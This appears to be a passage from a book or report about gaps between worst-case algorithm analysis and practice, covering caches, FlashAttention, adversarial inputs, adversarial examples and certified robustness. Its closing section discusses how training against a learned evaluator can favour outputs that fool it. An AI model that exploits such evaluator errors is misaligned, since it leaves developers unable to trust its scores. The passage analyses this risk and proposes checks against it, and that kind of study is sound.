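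Pass starts from an identity that obtains c + 2 polynomial products from c multiplications of slightly longer polynomials. Applying it in two variables gives (c + 2)² products from c² multiplications. For c = 4, 16 multiplications give 36 products, 26 of which have the right form for the next step. Using many more variables gives a rule like Strassen's, but for a much larger grid of blocks.

The exponent gets closer to 9/4 only as this building block grows. With enough variables, c = 3 gives exponents just above 2.69, c = 10 just above 2.37, and c = 100 just above 2.26. Pass calls the hidden constants enormous and describes the algorithm as "galactic", a term for algorithms that have excellent asymptotic bounds but beat the alternatives only at sizes nobody will ever reach.

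*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proves that the ingredients of OpenAI's argument cannot give a bound below 9/4 on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication. On November 24, OpenAI proved that no other method can either, so ω is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, expects no change to practical computing.

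The arithmetic for n = 10,000 shows why. The table leaves out all hidden constants.

| Exponent | Operations at n = 10,000 | Gain over n³ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (standard method) | 10^12 | – |
| 2.81 (Strassen) | 1.7 × 10^11 | 6 times |
| 2.371 (best before September 2026) | 3 × 10^9 | 330 times |
| 2.25 (OpenAI) | 10^9 | 1,000 times |

A hidden constant 1,000 times larger than the standard method's cancels the whole gain at this size. If the constant is a million times larger, the algorithm is faster only above n = 10^8. A single matrix of that size has 10^16 entries and takes up 40 petabytes at four bytes per entry.

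GPU libraries, which do most of the matrix multiplication for neural networks, normally use the standard n³ method. They cut the matrices into tiles that fit in the chip's fast memory and pass the tiles to circuits built for multiplying small blocks. The extra additions in Strassen's algorithm can't use those circuits in the same way. They also need temporary storage and can increase rounding errors, which matter more when each number has only 8 or 16 bits.

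### Can impractical results become practical?

Some impractical methods become useful later. In the early 1960s, Robert Gallager devised low-density parity-check codes, which correct errors in transmitted data. Decoding long codes of this type was too demanding for computers of the time, and engineers mostly ignored them until the 1990s, but Wi-Fi and 5G now use them.

Faster hardware was a large part of that success, but it cannot make an algorithm practical if the crossover size exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. That would take new ideas, like those behind Karmarkar's practical successor to the ellipsoid method. Such ideas can come quickly. In a paper dated four days after the ETH refutations became public, Majdoddin reduced the crossover size of Anthropic's algorithm from 2^33858 clauses to about 2^417, for formulas with one clause per variable.

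The same paper proves that, for a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's and its known variants, better constants cannot bring the crossover size for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. OpenAI's algorithm is outside this class, but Majdoddin estimates that its crossover size would remain near 2^370000 even with improvements that nobody has yet proved.

The prospects for matrix multiplication are less clear. OpenAI's lower bound, which holds for every n ≥ 2 and not just asymptotically, shows that any algorithm for multiplying n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000, that is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the standard method. The bound therefore allows a method that needs several hundred times fewer multiplications at that size, but nobody has found one that is also fast on real hardware.

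## Memory caches and the true cost of an operation

Ranking matrix multiplication algorithms by how many multiplications they perform ignores the time spent fetching the numbers from memory. Fetching a number from main memory can take 50 times as long as fetching it from the nearest cache, a small, fast memory beside the processor. An analysis that leaves this out can be wrong about which of two algorithms is faster, even on large inputs.

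### The memory hierarchy and the uniform-cost model

Processors have several levels of cache, and the larger levels are slower. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives these typical figures, in processor clock cycles.

| Level | Size | Access time |
|---|---|---|
| L1 cache | 32–64 KB | 4 cycles |
| L2 cache | 256 KB–1 MB | 10 cycles |
| L3 cache | Several to tens of MB | 40 cycles |
| Main memory | Gigabytes | 200 cycles (about 100 nanoseconds) |

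Measurements on particular chips are similar. *Otus Supercomputer* (2025) reports that accessing the three caches of an AMD server processor takes about 4, 7–18 and 23–50 cycles. On the graphics chips (GPUs) that run most AI models, *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) found that accessing main memory takes about 14 times as long as accessing the L1 cache. Accessing a hard disk takes around 10 milliseconds, or 100,000 times as long as main memory.

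A cache miss occurs when a program needs an item that is not in the cache. The hardware then loads the whole block of data containing that item, typically 64 bytes, or eight 8-byte numbers. This saves time when the program soon uses the same item again or moves on to its neighbors.

Algorithm analysis usually uses the uniform-cost model, which counts every memory access as one unit of time, wherever the data is. On a machine with fixed access times, this cannot make an asymptotic bound false, because the error is at most a constant factor of about 50. But log2(n) is only about 30 for a billion items, so a factor of 50 can outweigh the difference between an algorithm that takes n steps and one that takes n·log2(n).

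The model was more accurate on older machines. *The Influence of Caches on the Performance of Sorting* (LaMarca and Ladner, 1999) reports that a cache miss took 6 cycles on the VAX-11/780 and 120 on the later AlphaServer 8400.

### Equal operation counts, unequal times

Suppose a program adds up 100 million 8-byte numbers. In an array, the numbers sit side by side, so the program has one cache miss for every eight numbers, or 12.5 million misses. In a linked list, each number is stored with the address of the next one, which can be anywhere in memory. If the list is scattered, nearly every number causes a miss. At 100 nanoseconds per miss, the array takes 1.25 seconds and the list takes about 10 seconds. The uniform-cost model predicts that the list takes at most twice as long as the array, because the program also has to read the addresses.

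The real gap is often larger, because processors detect sequential access and prefetch the next blocks, loading them before they are needed. Prefetching is harder for a linked list, since the processor normally has to load each item to find the address of the next. *NVIDIA Vera* (2026) timed walks through randomly ordered chains of addresses. On AMD and Intel processors, the time per step jumped whenever the data outgrew a cache. On Nvidia's Vera, some steps were too fast for data that should have outgrown the L2 cache, so the hardware must have prefetched it. The time it takes to follow a list therefore depends on the chip as well as the list.

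The order of a program's loops can matter just as much. To multiply matrices A and B, the standard method adds up the products A[i,k]·B[k,j] in three nested loops over i, j and k. The number of multiplications is the same in any loop order. But many languages store matrices row by row, so if k is the innermost loop, each step moves down a column of B and into a different block, whereas if j is innermost, each step moves along a row and eight steps share a block.

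The table gives the approximate number of L1 misses for n = 4,000, assuming a 48 KB cache that always discards the least recently used block. In the last row, the program uses tiles, as GPU libraries do, and finishes its work on a few of them before loading more.

| Order of work | Multiplications | L1 misses |
|---|---|---|
| k innermost | 64 billion | 72 billion |
| j innermost | 64 billion | 16 billion |
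| Tiles of 32 × 32 | 64 billion | 0.5 billion |

Running times differ by a smaller factor than miss counts do, because the larger caches serve most L1 misses. Still, tiling reduces misses by a factor of 144 without reducing the number of multiplications, while one level of Strassen's method saves an eighth of the multiplications.

### LaMarca and Ladner's sorting experiments

LaMarca and Ladner tested how much caches matter for sorting. They ran carefully optimized programs on a DEC AlphaStation 250, whose 2 MB cache held four 8-byte numbers per block. They also counted misses in a simulated cache of the same size. Their largest inputs had 4,096,000 random numbers.

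Heapsort arranges the numbers in a tree called a heap, with the smallest at the top, and repeatedly removes the top one. Each node usually has two children, but LaMarca and Ladner gave each node four and positioned the array so that all four shared one cache block. On the largest input, this version had less than half as many cache misses as the usual one and sorted 81 percent faster. Some of the gain came from executing fewer instructions, so this experiment alone doesn't isolate the effect of the cache.

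Their mergesort experiment separates the two effects better. The standard program makes 20 merging passes over the largest input, and each pass reloads all the data because it doesn't fit in the cache. A modified version sorts cache-sized pieces first and then merges them all in a single pass. It executed 75 percent more instructions but was up to 70 percent faster.

Counting instructions gave the wrong ranking for radix sort. Radix sort distributes numbers by their digits instead of comparing them, so the lower bound for comparison sorting doesn't apply, and it takes time proportional to n. It executed the fewest instructions of any program in the study. A tuned version of quicksort, which repeatedly splits the list into smaller and larger numbers, executed more than three times as many. But quicksort was 24 percent faster on the largest input, because radix sort had more than twice as many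 cache misses.

LaMarca and Ladner also derived formulas for cache misses. For the modified mergesort, the formula gives 1 miss per number sorted, and the simulation showed slightly more than 1. For radix sort, the formula gives about 3.2, and the simulation showed slightly more than 3. These predictions are much better than those of most worst-case bounds, although they are for misses and not running time.

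The formulas require, among other things, that neighboring pages of memory do not map to the same place in the cache, which depends on how the operating system assigns them. The heapsort improvement was similar on all five machines that LaMarca and Ladner tried, but the gain from sorting cache-sized pieces first varied a lot, partly because some operating systems placed pages less carefully.

Programmers have not always adopted such redesigns. In *SimdQuickHeap*, Breitling, Groot Koerkamp and Williams write that the binary heap is probably still the most widely used structure for retrieving the smallest item, despite its frequent cache misses.

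### Counting block transfers

In 1988, Alok Aggarwal and Jeffrey Vitter published a model for analyzing algorithms on data too large for main memory. In this external-memory model, a fast memory holds M items and a slow memory holds the rest. Each transfer moves a block of B neighboring items between them. The model counts only the number of transfers an algorithm makes, not its calculations.

Reading N items in order costs N/B transfers. Sorting them costs, up to a constant factor,

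(N/B) · log_{M/B}(N/B).

Mergesort achieves this as follows:

1. Load M items at a time, sort them in fast memory and write them back. This produces N/M sorted runs.
2. Merge about M/B runs at once, keeping one block of each in fast memory.
3. Repeat step 2 until one run remains.

Each pass reads and writes all N/B blocks. The first pass and the merging passes total 1 + log_{M/B}(N/M), which equals log_{M/B}(N/B). Aggarwal and Vitter also proved a matching lower bound for comparison sorting.

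Suppose a disk holds N = 10^12 numbers, main memory holds M = 10^9, and a block holds B = 10^5. The first pass leaves 1,000 sorted runs, and a second pass can merge them all, for a total of 40 million block transfers. Merging two runs at a time would take ten merging passes and bring the total to 220 million. Under the uniform-cost model, the two methods are about equally fast, because merging 1,000 runs at once takes about as many comparisons as ten rounds of merging pairs.

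Looking up one key among 10^9 sorted keys shows the same effect. Binary search checks the middle key, discards half the list and repeats, which takes about 30 probes. If a block holds 500 keys, the last several probes fall within one block, so the search reads about 22 blocks, which takes about 0.22 seconds at 10 milliseconds per read.

A B-tree with 500 keys in each node divides the remaining range into 501 parts at each level. Three levels can hold about 126 million keys and four levels about 63 billion, so a lookup reads 4 blocks and takes 0.04 seconds. The lookup needs about 9 comparisons in each node, or 36 in total, slightly more than binary search. The B-tree is no better than binary search under the uniform-cost model, but databases use B-trees and their variants because block reads take most of the time.

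The external-memory model fits caches less well than disks. LaMarca and Ladner point out that calculation time is not negligible next to a cache miss, so a program can run slower if it executes too many extra instructions in order to avoid misses. A program also cannot choose which block a hardware cache evicts, whereas the model assumes it has full control.

### Cache-oblivious algorithms

An algorithm designed for a particular cache size M and block size B may need retuning on a different machine, and computers have several levels of cache with different values of each. In 1999, Matteo Frigo, Charles Leiserson, Harald Prokop and Sridhar Ramachandran introduced cache-oblivious algorithms, which don't use M or B but still come within a constant factor of the lowest possible number of transfers.

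Cache-oblivious algorithms usually work by recursion. To multiply two n×n matrices, the algorithm splits each into quarters, then splits the quarters, and so on. At some depth the pieces fit in the L2 cache, and a few levels deeper they fit in L1. The same holds for any other cache. For a cache that holds M matrix entries in lines of B entries each, the number of transfers is n³/(B·√M), up to a constant factor. Tiling with a well-chosen tile size achieves the same bound, but the recursive algorithm doesn't require anyone to choose a size.

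The cache-oblivious algorithm funnelsort achieves Aggarwal and Vitter's bound for sorting. Its original analysis assumes that M is at least about B². A 48 KB cache with 64-byte blocks satisfies this, since M is 6,144 numbers and B² is 64. The disk example above doesn't, since M is 10^9 and B² is 10^10, but later versions of the algorithm need a weaker assumption. In tests by Brodal and co-authors, a funnelsort program sorting in main memory was at least as fast as the programs tuned to the cache. On disk, it was slower than a careful mergesort that combines many runs at once.

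The proofs also assume that the cache always evicts the best possible block, which requires knowing future requests. Worst-case analysis at first produced useless results on whether real caches come close enough to this ideal.

### Page replacement

A cache has room for k pages, where a page is a fixed-size unit of data. If a program requests a page that isn't in the cache, a page fault occurs, and the system must evict a page to make room. The least recently used (LRU) policy evicts the page that has gone unused the longest. First-in first-out (FIFO) evicts the page that entered the cache first. LRU usually has fewer faults in practice, because programs tend to return to pages they used recently.

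Worst-case analysis cannot rank the two policies. If the cache holds k pages and the program uses k + 1, one page is always missing from a full cache, and in the worst sequence every request is for that page. Every deterministic policy therefore has a worst-case fault rate of 100 percent. On the same sequence, a policy that evicts the page whose next request is furthest in the future would have at most about one fault in every k requests, but using it requires knowing the requests in advance.

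In 1985, Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan proposed comparing each policy with this ideal one. A policy has competitive ratio c if, on every sequence, it has at most c times as many faults as the ideal policy, plus a fixed number. LRU and FIFO both have ratio k, the lowest possible for a deterministic policy, so the comparison still doesn't distinguish them. Even a policy that empties the whole cache whenever it is full has ratio k. For k = 10,000, this ratio allows LRU 10,000 times as many faults as the ideal policy.

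Sleator and Tarjan got a more useful result by giving the ideal policy a smaller cache. If it has room for h pages and LRU has room for k, the ratio is k/(k − h + 1). For k = 10,000 and h = 5,000, that is just under 2. Doubling the cache thus largely makes up for not having information about the future. This supports assuming ideal eviction in cache-oblivious analysis, since halving M usually changes those bounds only by a constant factor.

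To separate LRU from FIFO, Susanne Albers and colleagues added an assumption about the requests. They described a program's locality by a function f(w), the largest number of different pages in any w consecutive requests. If f(w) = w, the program may never return to a page. If f(w) grows much more slowly than w, the program mostly reuses the same pages. For suitable functions f, they proved that LRU's fault rate is at most

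(k − 1) / (f⁻¹(k + 1) − 2),

where f⁻¹(m) is the length of the shortest stretch of requests that can contain m different pages. No deterministic policy has a better worst-case rate for any such f and k, and FIFO's is strictly worse for some of them.

Suppose f(w) is √w, rounded up, and the cache holds 100 pages. A stretch with 101 different pages must contain at least 10,001 requests, so the bound is 99/9,999, or about 1 percent, compared with 100 percent in the original worst-case prediction for the same cache. The improvement comes entirely from the assumption about locality, which a programmer can check for past runs by recording a program's requests.

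### FlashAttention

Attention is the part of a Transformer (the standard design for language models) that combines information from different positions in a text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it starts with three matrices Q, K and V, each with N rows and d columns. It multiplies Q by the transpose of K to get an N × N table of scores, turns each row into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the rows of V.

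Standard programs wrote the N × N table to the GPU's main memory and read it back for the next step. With N = 1,024 and d = 64, Q has 65,536 entries and the table has over a million. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoided these transfers of the table by loading tiles of Q, K and V into the chip's small, fast memory and finishing the work on each tile there.

The difficulty is that each weight depends on its entire row, because the weight of score s_j is e^(s_j) divided by the sum of e^s over all the row's scores. FlashAttention keeps a running sum and subtracts the largest score so far from each exponent to avoid overflow. If the first tile has scores 1 and 2, the sum is e^(1−2) + e^(2−2) = 1.368. If the next tile has score 4, the program multiplies the old sum by e^(2−4) and adds e^(4−4), which gives 1.185, the same sum it would get from all three scores at once. Rescaling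 the running average of V in the same way gives the exact result without storing the full table.

Training also requires a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the model. During this pass, FlashAttention recalculates the scores instead of loading them from memory. Under the uniform-cost model, the extra arithmetic should make it slower. Dao and colleagues measured both programs on an Nvidia A100 GPU with the settings of GPT-2 medium, an older language model.

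| Forward and backward pass | Standard | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | 66.6 billion | 75.2 billion |
| Main memory traffic | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention did 13 percent more arithmetic than standard attention, but it cut memory traffic by a factor of 9.2 and running time by a factor of 5.7. Counting traffic correctly predicted that it would be faster, but overestimated the speedup. Dao and colleagues also proved that, ignoring constant factors, FlashAttention needs about N²d²/M memory accesses, while the standard method needs Nd + N². They proved that no exact method can improve on FlashAttention's growth rate across all fast-memory sizes M between d and Nd.

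Both amounts of traffic are quadratic in N, so the gain is a factor that an asymptotic bound in N leaves out. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that FlashAttention's arithmetic is also quadratic. Earlier approximate methods used arithmetic that grows only about linearly with N, but many were no faster in practice. In Dao and colleagues' tests, the approximate methods started to overtake FlashAttention between 512 and 1,024 tokens.

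### When the bottleneck moves

Memory traffic predicts running time only while it is the bottleneck. Dao and colleagues found that larger tiles reduced both traffic and time up to a tile width of 256, beyond which other factors, such as arithmetic, limited speed. At the A100's peak rate of 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second, moving FlashAttention's 4.4 GB would take 2 to 3 milliseconds. FlashAttention ran for 7.3 milliseconds, so something other than memory traffic accounted for most of the remaining time.

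Arithmetic operations also differ in speed. Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, notes that the A100's circuits for matrix multiplication perform 312 trillion operations per second, while its other circuits perform 19.5 trillion, making them 16 times slower. Reducing the number of these slower operations and dividing the work better among the chip's processors made FlashAttention about twice as fast. On the H100, the next generation of GPU, FlashAttention-2 reached only 35 percent of the chip's peak speed. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024), in *FlashAttention-3*, raised this to 75 percent, partly by moving data and calculating at the same time.

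Nvidia's next design, Blackwell, doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but left the circuits for exponentials unchanged. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues calculated that a 128 × 128 tile of scores with d = 128 needs 1,024 cycles for matrix multiplication and another 1,024 for exponentials. On the H100, the multiplications would have taken 2,048 cycles, so the exponentials mattered much less. FlashAttention-4 calculates some exponentials with ordinary multiplications and additions, which other circuits can do in parallel. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) then gained another 7.3 percent on average, partly by removing most of the rescaling steps.

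The theorem about memory traffic remained true on all of these chips, but it became less useful for predicting running time as other resources became scarce. Replacing a false assumption about how long operations take with a better one therefore makes predictions reliable only for machines whose bottleneck the new assumption describes. Engineers can often identify a machine's bottleneck before writing a program, because manufacturers publish chip speeds and benchmarks can measure the rest.

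## When an opponent chooses the input

The simplex method and CDCL both take exponential time in the worst case, but many users never notice because ordinary inputs don't resemble the worst ones. They can rely on this only when nobody is trying to supply a bad input. A public web server accepts data from anyone, including people who want it to fail and can search for the input that slows it down most. Smoothed analysis gives no guarantee here, because it assumes that inputs contain random noise, and an opponent can send the exact bad input.

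### Quicksort

Quicksort picks one item from a list as the pivot, separates the smaller items from the larger ones, and sorts each part the same way. If the items are in random order, the average number of comparisons grows like n·log(n) and is about 57,000 for 4,096 items. If every pivot is the smallest item left, each round removes only one item, and the total is n(n − 1)/2, or about 8.4 million for the same list size.

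*Killing Quicksort* (research!rsc, 2008) points out that most versions of quicksort make no random choices, so their speed depends on whether the input is random enough. Most programmers nevertheless treat quicksort as an n·log(n) algorithm.

*A Killer Adversary for Quicksort* (McIlroy, 1999) describes a short program that finds a bad input for almost any version of quicksort. A general-purpose sorting routine compares items only by calling a function that the user supplies. McIlroy's function leaves the order of the items undecided for as long as possible, then settles it so that each pivot is smaller than almost all the other items. With this function, the Digital Unix routine needed n²/4 comparisons to sort n items. The Irix routine did no better, although it took the median of three items as its pivot, a common precaution.

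A comment in OpenBSD's *antiqsort.c*, a test program based on McIlroy's, lists the number of comparisons for 4,096 items.

| Algorithm | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Quicksort with random pivots | 8,388,649 |
| Bentley and McIlroy's quicksort | 1,645,585 |
| Introsort | 151,580 |
| Heapsort | 48,233 |

Quicksort with random pivots takes an expected n·log(n) comparisons on every list, provided that the list does not depend on the random choices. The first row does not contradict this theorem, because McIlroy's function decides the order in response to the pivots the routine picks. An outsider who has to send a complete list in advance would have to predict the random numbers. That is possible if the program always starts its random number generator from the same seed, as the forum post *Worst-case performance of quickSort / getPivot* explains.

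Introsort, which David Musser published in 1997, is the usual fix. It runs quicksort but switches to heapsort if the splits go too deep. For n = 4,096, a limit of 2·log2(n) is 24 levels, so quicksort can waste about 24 × 4,096 = 98,000 comparisons before the switch, which roughly accounts for the figure in the table. Introsort's n·log(n) bound holds for every input, regardless of who chose it or when.

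### Hash-table flooding

A hash table stores items in numbered buckets. A hash function calculates a bucket number from each item, so a program can find an item by searching one bucket. If the items spread out evenly, inserting n of them takes time proportional to n. If they all land in the same bucket, the program compares each new item with all the earlier ones, and the total time is proportional to n².

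With random data, the chance that ten items all land in the same one of 1,000 buckets is 1 in 10^27. But in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2003), Crosby and Wallach showed that someone who knows the hash function can calculate items that collide. They prepared about 90,000 short colliding strings for each of two versions of the programming language Perl, which used different hash functions, and loaded both sets into both versions.

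| Strings prepared for | Time in Perl 5.6.1 | Time in Perl 5.8.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Perl 5.6.1 | 6,506 seconds | Under 2 seconds |
| Perl 5.8.0 | Under 2 seconds | 6,838 seconds |

The strings were harmless in the version they did not target, so the slowdown of more than 3,000 times came from matching the strings to the hash function. Finding the strings took about an hour of computing.

Crosby and Wallach also tested Bro, a program that watches network traffic for intruders. It took 0.86 minutes to process about 65,000 random packets and 44.5 minutes to process the same number of chosen ones. In a live test, chosen packets made Bro miss 71 percent of its traffic, even though they arrived more slowly than a dial-up modem could send them. The effect on the web cache Squid was much smaller, raising its running time from 10.6 minutes to 14.6. Some programs were safe because they limited the size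 of the input. The web server Apache, for example, accepted at most 100 header fields per request, too few for quadratic time to be a problem.

Larry Carter and Mark Wegman introduced a fix, universal hashing, in 1979. The program picks a random key when it starts, which selects one hash function from a large family. Any two different items collide with probability at most some small ε. If ε is 1/b for a table with b buckets, a new item shares its bucket with at most n/b of the n earlier items on average. The expected time for all insertions is then proportional to the number of items, as long as the table has about as many buckets as items.

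This bound holds for any set of items that the sender chose without knowing the key, even if the sender is malicious. Keyed hashing thus restores the independence between the data and the hash function that the opponent had broken, but only as long as the key stays secret.

Textbooks had recommended universal hashing for hostile environments, but Crosby and Wallach found that programmers did not usually follow this advice. Some feared that universal hashing would be slow. On data too large for the processor's caches, a fast universal hash function handled 33 megabytes per second, compared with 50 for the simplest insecure one.

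### The Cloudflare outage of July 2019

A worst case can also occur by accident. Cloudflare relays web traffic for other companies' sites and filters out malicious requests. Its filter rules use regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of texts. On July 2, 2019, an engineer deployed a minor rule change, and the processors handling web traffic reached nearly 100 percent load worldwide. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, reports that traffic fell by 80 percent and the outage lasted 27 minutes.

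Part of the new pattern amounted to "any characters, then any characters, then an equals sign". Cloudflare's matching software used backtracking, so it tried one way of dividing the text between the two runs of characters and, if no equals sign followed, went back and tried another. If a text of n characters has no equals sign, the software has to try every combination of a starting point and two end points, of which there are roughly n³/6 when n is large. A text of 20 characters has 1,771 combinations, and Graham-Cumming counted 4,067 steps. A text of 1,000 characters has 168 million combinations. Some other patterns take exponential time.

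Matching has two inputs, a pattern and a text, and the engineer had unintentionally written a pattern that took too much processor time to match against ordinary web requests. There was no attacker, although Cloudflare's staff at first suspected a new type of attack. The company's tests checked whether rules caught the right requests, but not how much processor time they used. Some weeks earlier, engineers had also removed a safeguard against excessive processor use by mistake while trying to make the filter more efficient.

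Cloudflare restored the safeguard, inspected all 3,868 rules by hand and decided to switch to software that guarantees linear time. Ken Thompson had published a suitable method in 1968. It reads the text once and keeps a list of every place in the pattern that a match could have reached so far. The simplified pattern has five such places, so each character requires at most a few updates. This kind of software omits some features, such as requiring a later part of the text to repeat an earlier part, because nobody knows how to match such patterns in linear time.

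Like introsort, linear-time matching relies on a worst-case bound and doesn't need a secret. Such an algorithm is the safer fix when one exists with reasonable overhead, because a secret can leak.

### Accuracy on chosen images

No comparable worst-case bound exists for the accuracy of a typical neural network. Researchers usually measure an image classifier's accuracy on test images left out of its training data. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 10,000 test images, enough to estimate an accuracy of about 95 percent to within half a percentage point if future images come from the same source.

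An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. An attack program searches for the small changes that mislead the model most, often using the model's own internal calculations. The public leaderboard RobustBench reports accuracy on CIFAR-10 images when an attacker may change each color value by up to 8 of 255 levels, a change people barely notice. Its April 2026 version included these models.

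| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Jacobian regularization, an early defense | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| Best model listed | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last two models are almost equally accurate on ordinary images, so test accuracy doesn't even show which models are more accurate on images an opponent chooses. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the top-ranked model scored 75.22 percent on ordinary images and 42.66 percent under attack.

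The most successful models use adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the correct answers. This usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

A model's accuracy under attack is an upper limit on its true robustness, because a better attack may lower it. RobustBench lists one defense whose accuracy fell from 71.28 to 64.20 percent under a stronger attack, and another whose accuracy fell from 18.50 to 7.40 percent. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with a standard set of attacks, earlier evaluations were often more than 10 points too high.

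### Randomized smoothing

A certificate instead gives a lower limit, by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. Randomized smoothing can provide certificates for large networks. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image x, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every color value in each copy, runs the original classifier f on the noisy copies, and returns the most common answer.

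Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f gives the top answer with probability at least p > 1/2, no change to the image shorter than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all color values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a bell-curve variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326, so R is about 1.16.

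The proof finds the least favorable classifier that still gives the top answer with probability p. That classifier's answer changes at a flat boundary, which with these numbers is 1.16 from the image. If an attacker moves the image 0.5 toward the boundary, the top answer's probability falls from 99 to about 91 percent. It reaches 50 percent only at the boundary. The theorem makes no assumptions about f, so it applies even to networks whose inner workings nobody understands.

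Unlike the noise in smoothed analysis, this noise comes from the defender, who adds it after the opponent has chosen the input, so the opponent cannot leave it out. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) state in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that the opponent must not know the noise when choosing how to change the image. Otherwise the opponent could tailor the image to the particular noisy copies that the defender will test. Fresh random noise thus serves the same purpose as a hash table's secret key.

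Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates a lower bound for it from samples. The defender needs at least 688 noisy copies to establish p ≥ 0.99 with 99.9 percent confidence, even if the network gives the same answer for all of them. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each image from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories.

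### Certified accuracy in 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use a different type of certificate, based on a network whose output can never change by more than its input does. The gap between the network's top two scores therefore gives a safe radius. Computing this radius takes only one run per image and has no sampling error.

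| Work | Method | Images | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | Smoothing | ImageNet | 1.0 | 37% |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) | Smoothing | ImageNet | 0.14 | 56% |
| Hu and colleagues (2026) | LipNeXt | ImageNet | 1.0 | 22% |
| Hu and colleagues (2026) | LipNeXt | ImageNet | 0.14 | 41% |
| Hu and colleagues (2026) | LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 82% |
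| Hu and colleagues (2026) | LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 56% |

These numbers are not directly comparable with RobustBench's. Shifting every color value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels produces a change of length 1.74, much larger than any radius in the table.

Certificates can also understate robustness. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), accuracy under attack was always higher than certified accuracy, by up to 30 points. Part of this gap exists because accuracy under attack was measured only on inputs the model classified correctly before the attack. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so stronger ones might have narrowed the gap.

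Zargarbashi and colleagues consider it wasteful to run 2,000 noisy copies of every image when most inputs come from no attacker. Their method needs 51 runs, but its guarantee holds only on average. In their ImageNet test, they set it to wrongly approve at most 5 percent of inputs on average. The guarantee also requires the original images, before any attack, to resemble a sample that the defender collected earlier. An opponent who can pick the original image as well as the change to it breaks this requirement.

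### What a certificate leaves out

The certificate with radius 1.16 covers every change shorter than 1.16, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet. Many harmless-looking changes are longer. A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, and brightening every value by one level out of 255 is a change of length 1.52. Rotating the image, shifting it sideways or photographing the object from another angle usually changes the pixel values by much more.

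The smoothed classifier may well handle such changes correctly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, and evidence from other defenses is discouraging. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing.

A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can be certified. It applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network f. Cohen and colleagues add that an attacker may be able to make the smoothed classifier decline to answer, even inside the certified radius, by moving an image to where the top two answers are almost equally common.

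### Does optimization act like an opponent?

Training is also a search, because it adjusts a model to raise a score. For many AI systems, that score comes partly from another trained model that evaluates the outputs. Developers can find that this evaluator is nearly always right on a random sample of outputs. But training then favors the outputs that score highest, so the sample may no longer represent what the model produces.

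Suppose an evaluator wrongly gives full marks to one bad output in a million. Checking a few thousand random outputs will probably miss this error, but a search through ten million independent outputs has a 99.995 percent chance of finding it at least once. This can happen without anyone wanting the evaluator to fail, as it did with Cloudflare's filter.

How much an evaluator's errors matter depends on how rare good outputs are. Suppose the evaluator wrongly gives full marks to one output in a million. If one in a thousand is good and gets full marks, good outputs outnumber errors among the top scorers by 1,000 to 1, and the search does little harm. If only one in a billion is good, errors outnumber good outputs by 1,000 to 1. Optimization is therefore most like an opponent when a task is so hard that outputs that fool the evaluator are more common than good ones.

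The comparison with an opponent may go too far. An attack program searches directly for errors, while training optimizes a score that usually rises when the work improves. Searches with other goals can miss bad cases for decades, as companies looking for savings have missed the Klee-Minty cube. Such searches can even make inputs easier, as when engineers adapt a chip design to a SAT solver.

Developers also control the training process, whereas a company under attack does not control its attackers. They can keep a second evaluator out of training and use it only for checking. Like a secret key, it stays independent of the search, at least until developers start using its results to choose between models. McIlroy's program gives some reason for optimism because it was specific to quicksort, and it produced the easiest possible input when he ran it against insertion sort. Neural networks are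 less reassuring, since adversarial examples for one network often fool others, and two evaluators trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

Developers can partly settle the question by running searches of increasing size, having people check the top-scoring outputs from each, and seeing whether the evaluator's error rate rises. If the error rate rises, the evaluator's average accuracy is the wrong guarantee to rely on. If it stays flat, that is evidence only for searches up to the size tested and for errors that the human checkers can recognize.

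## Predictions that held, some of them from false preconditions

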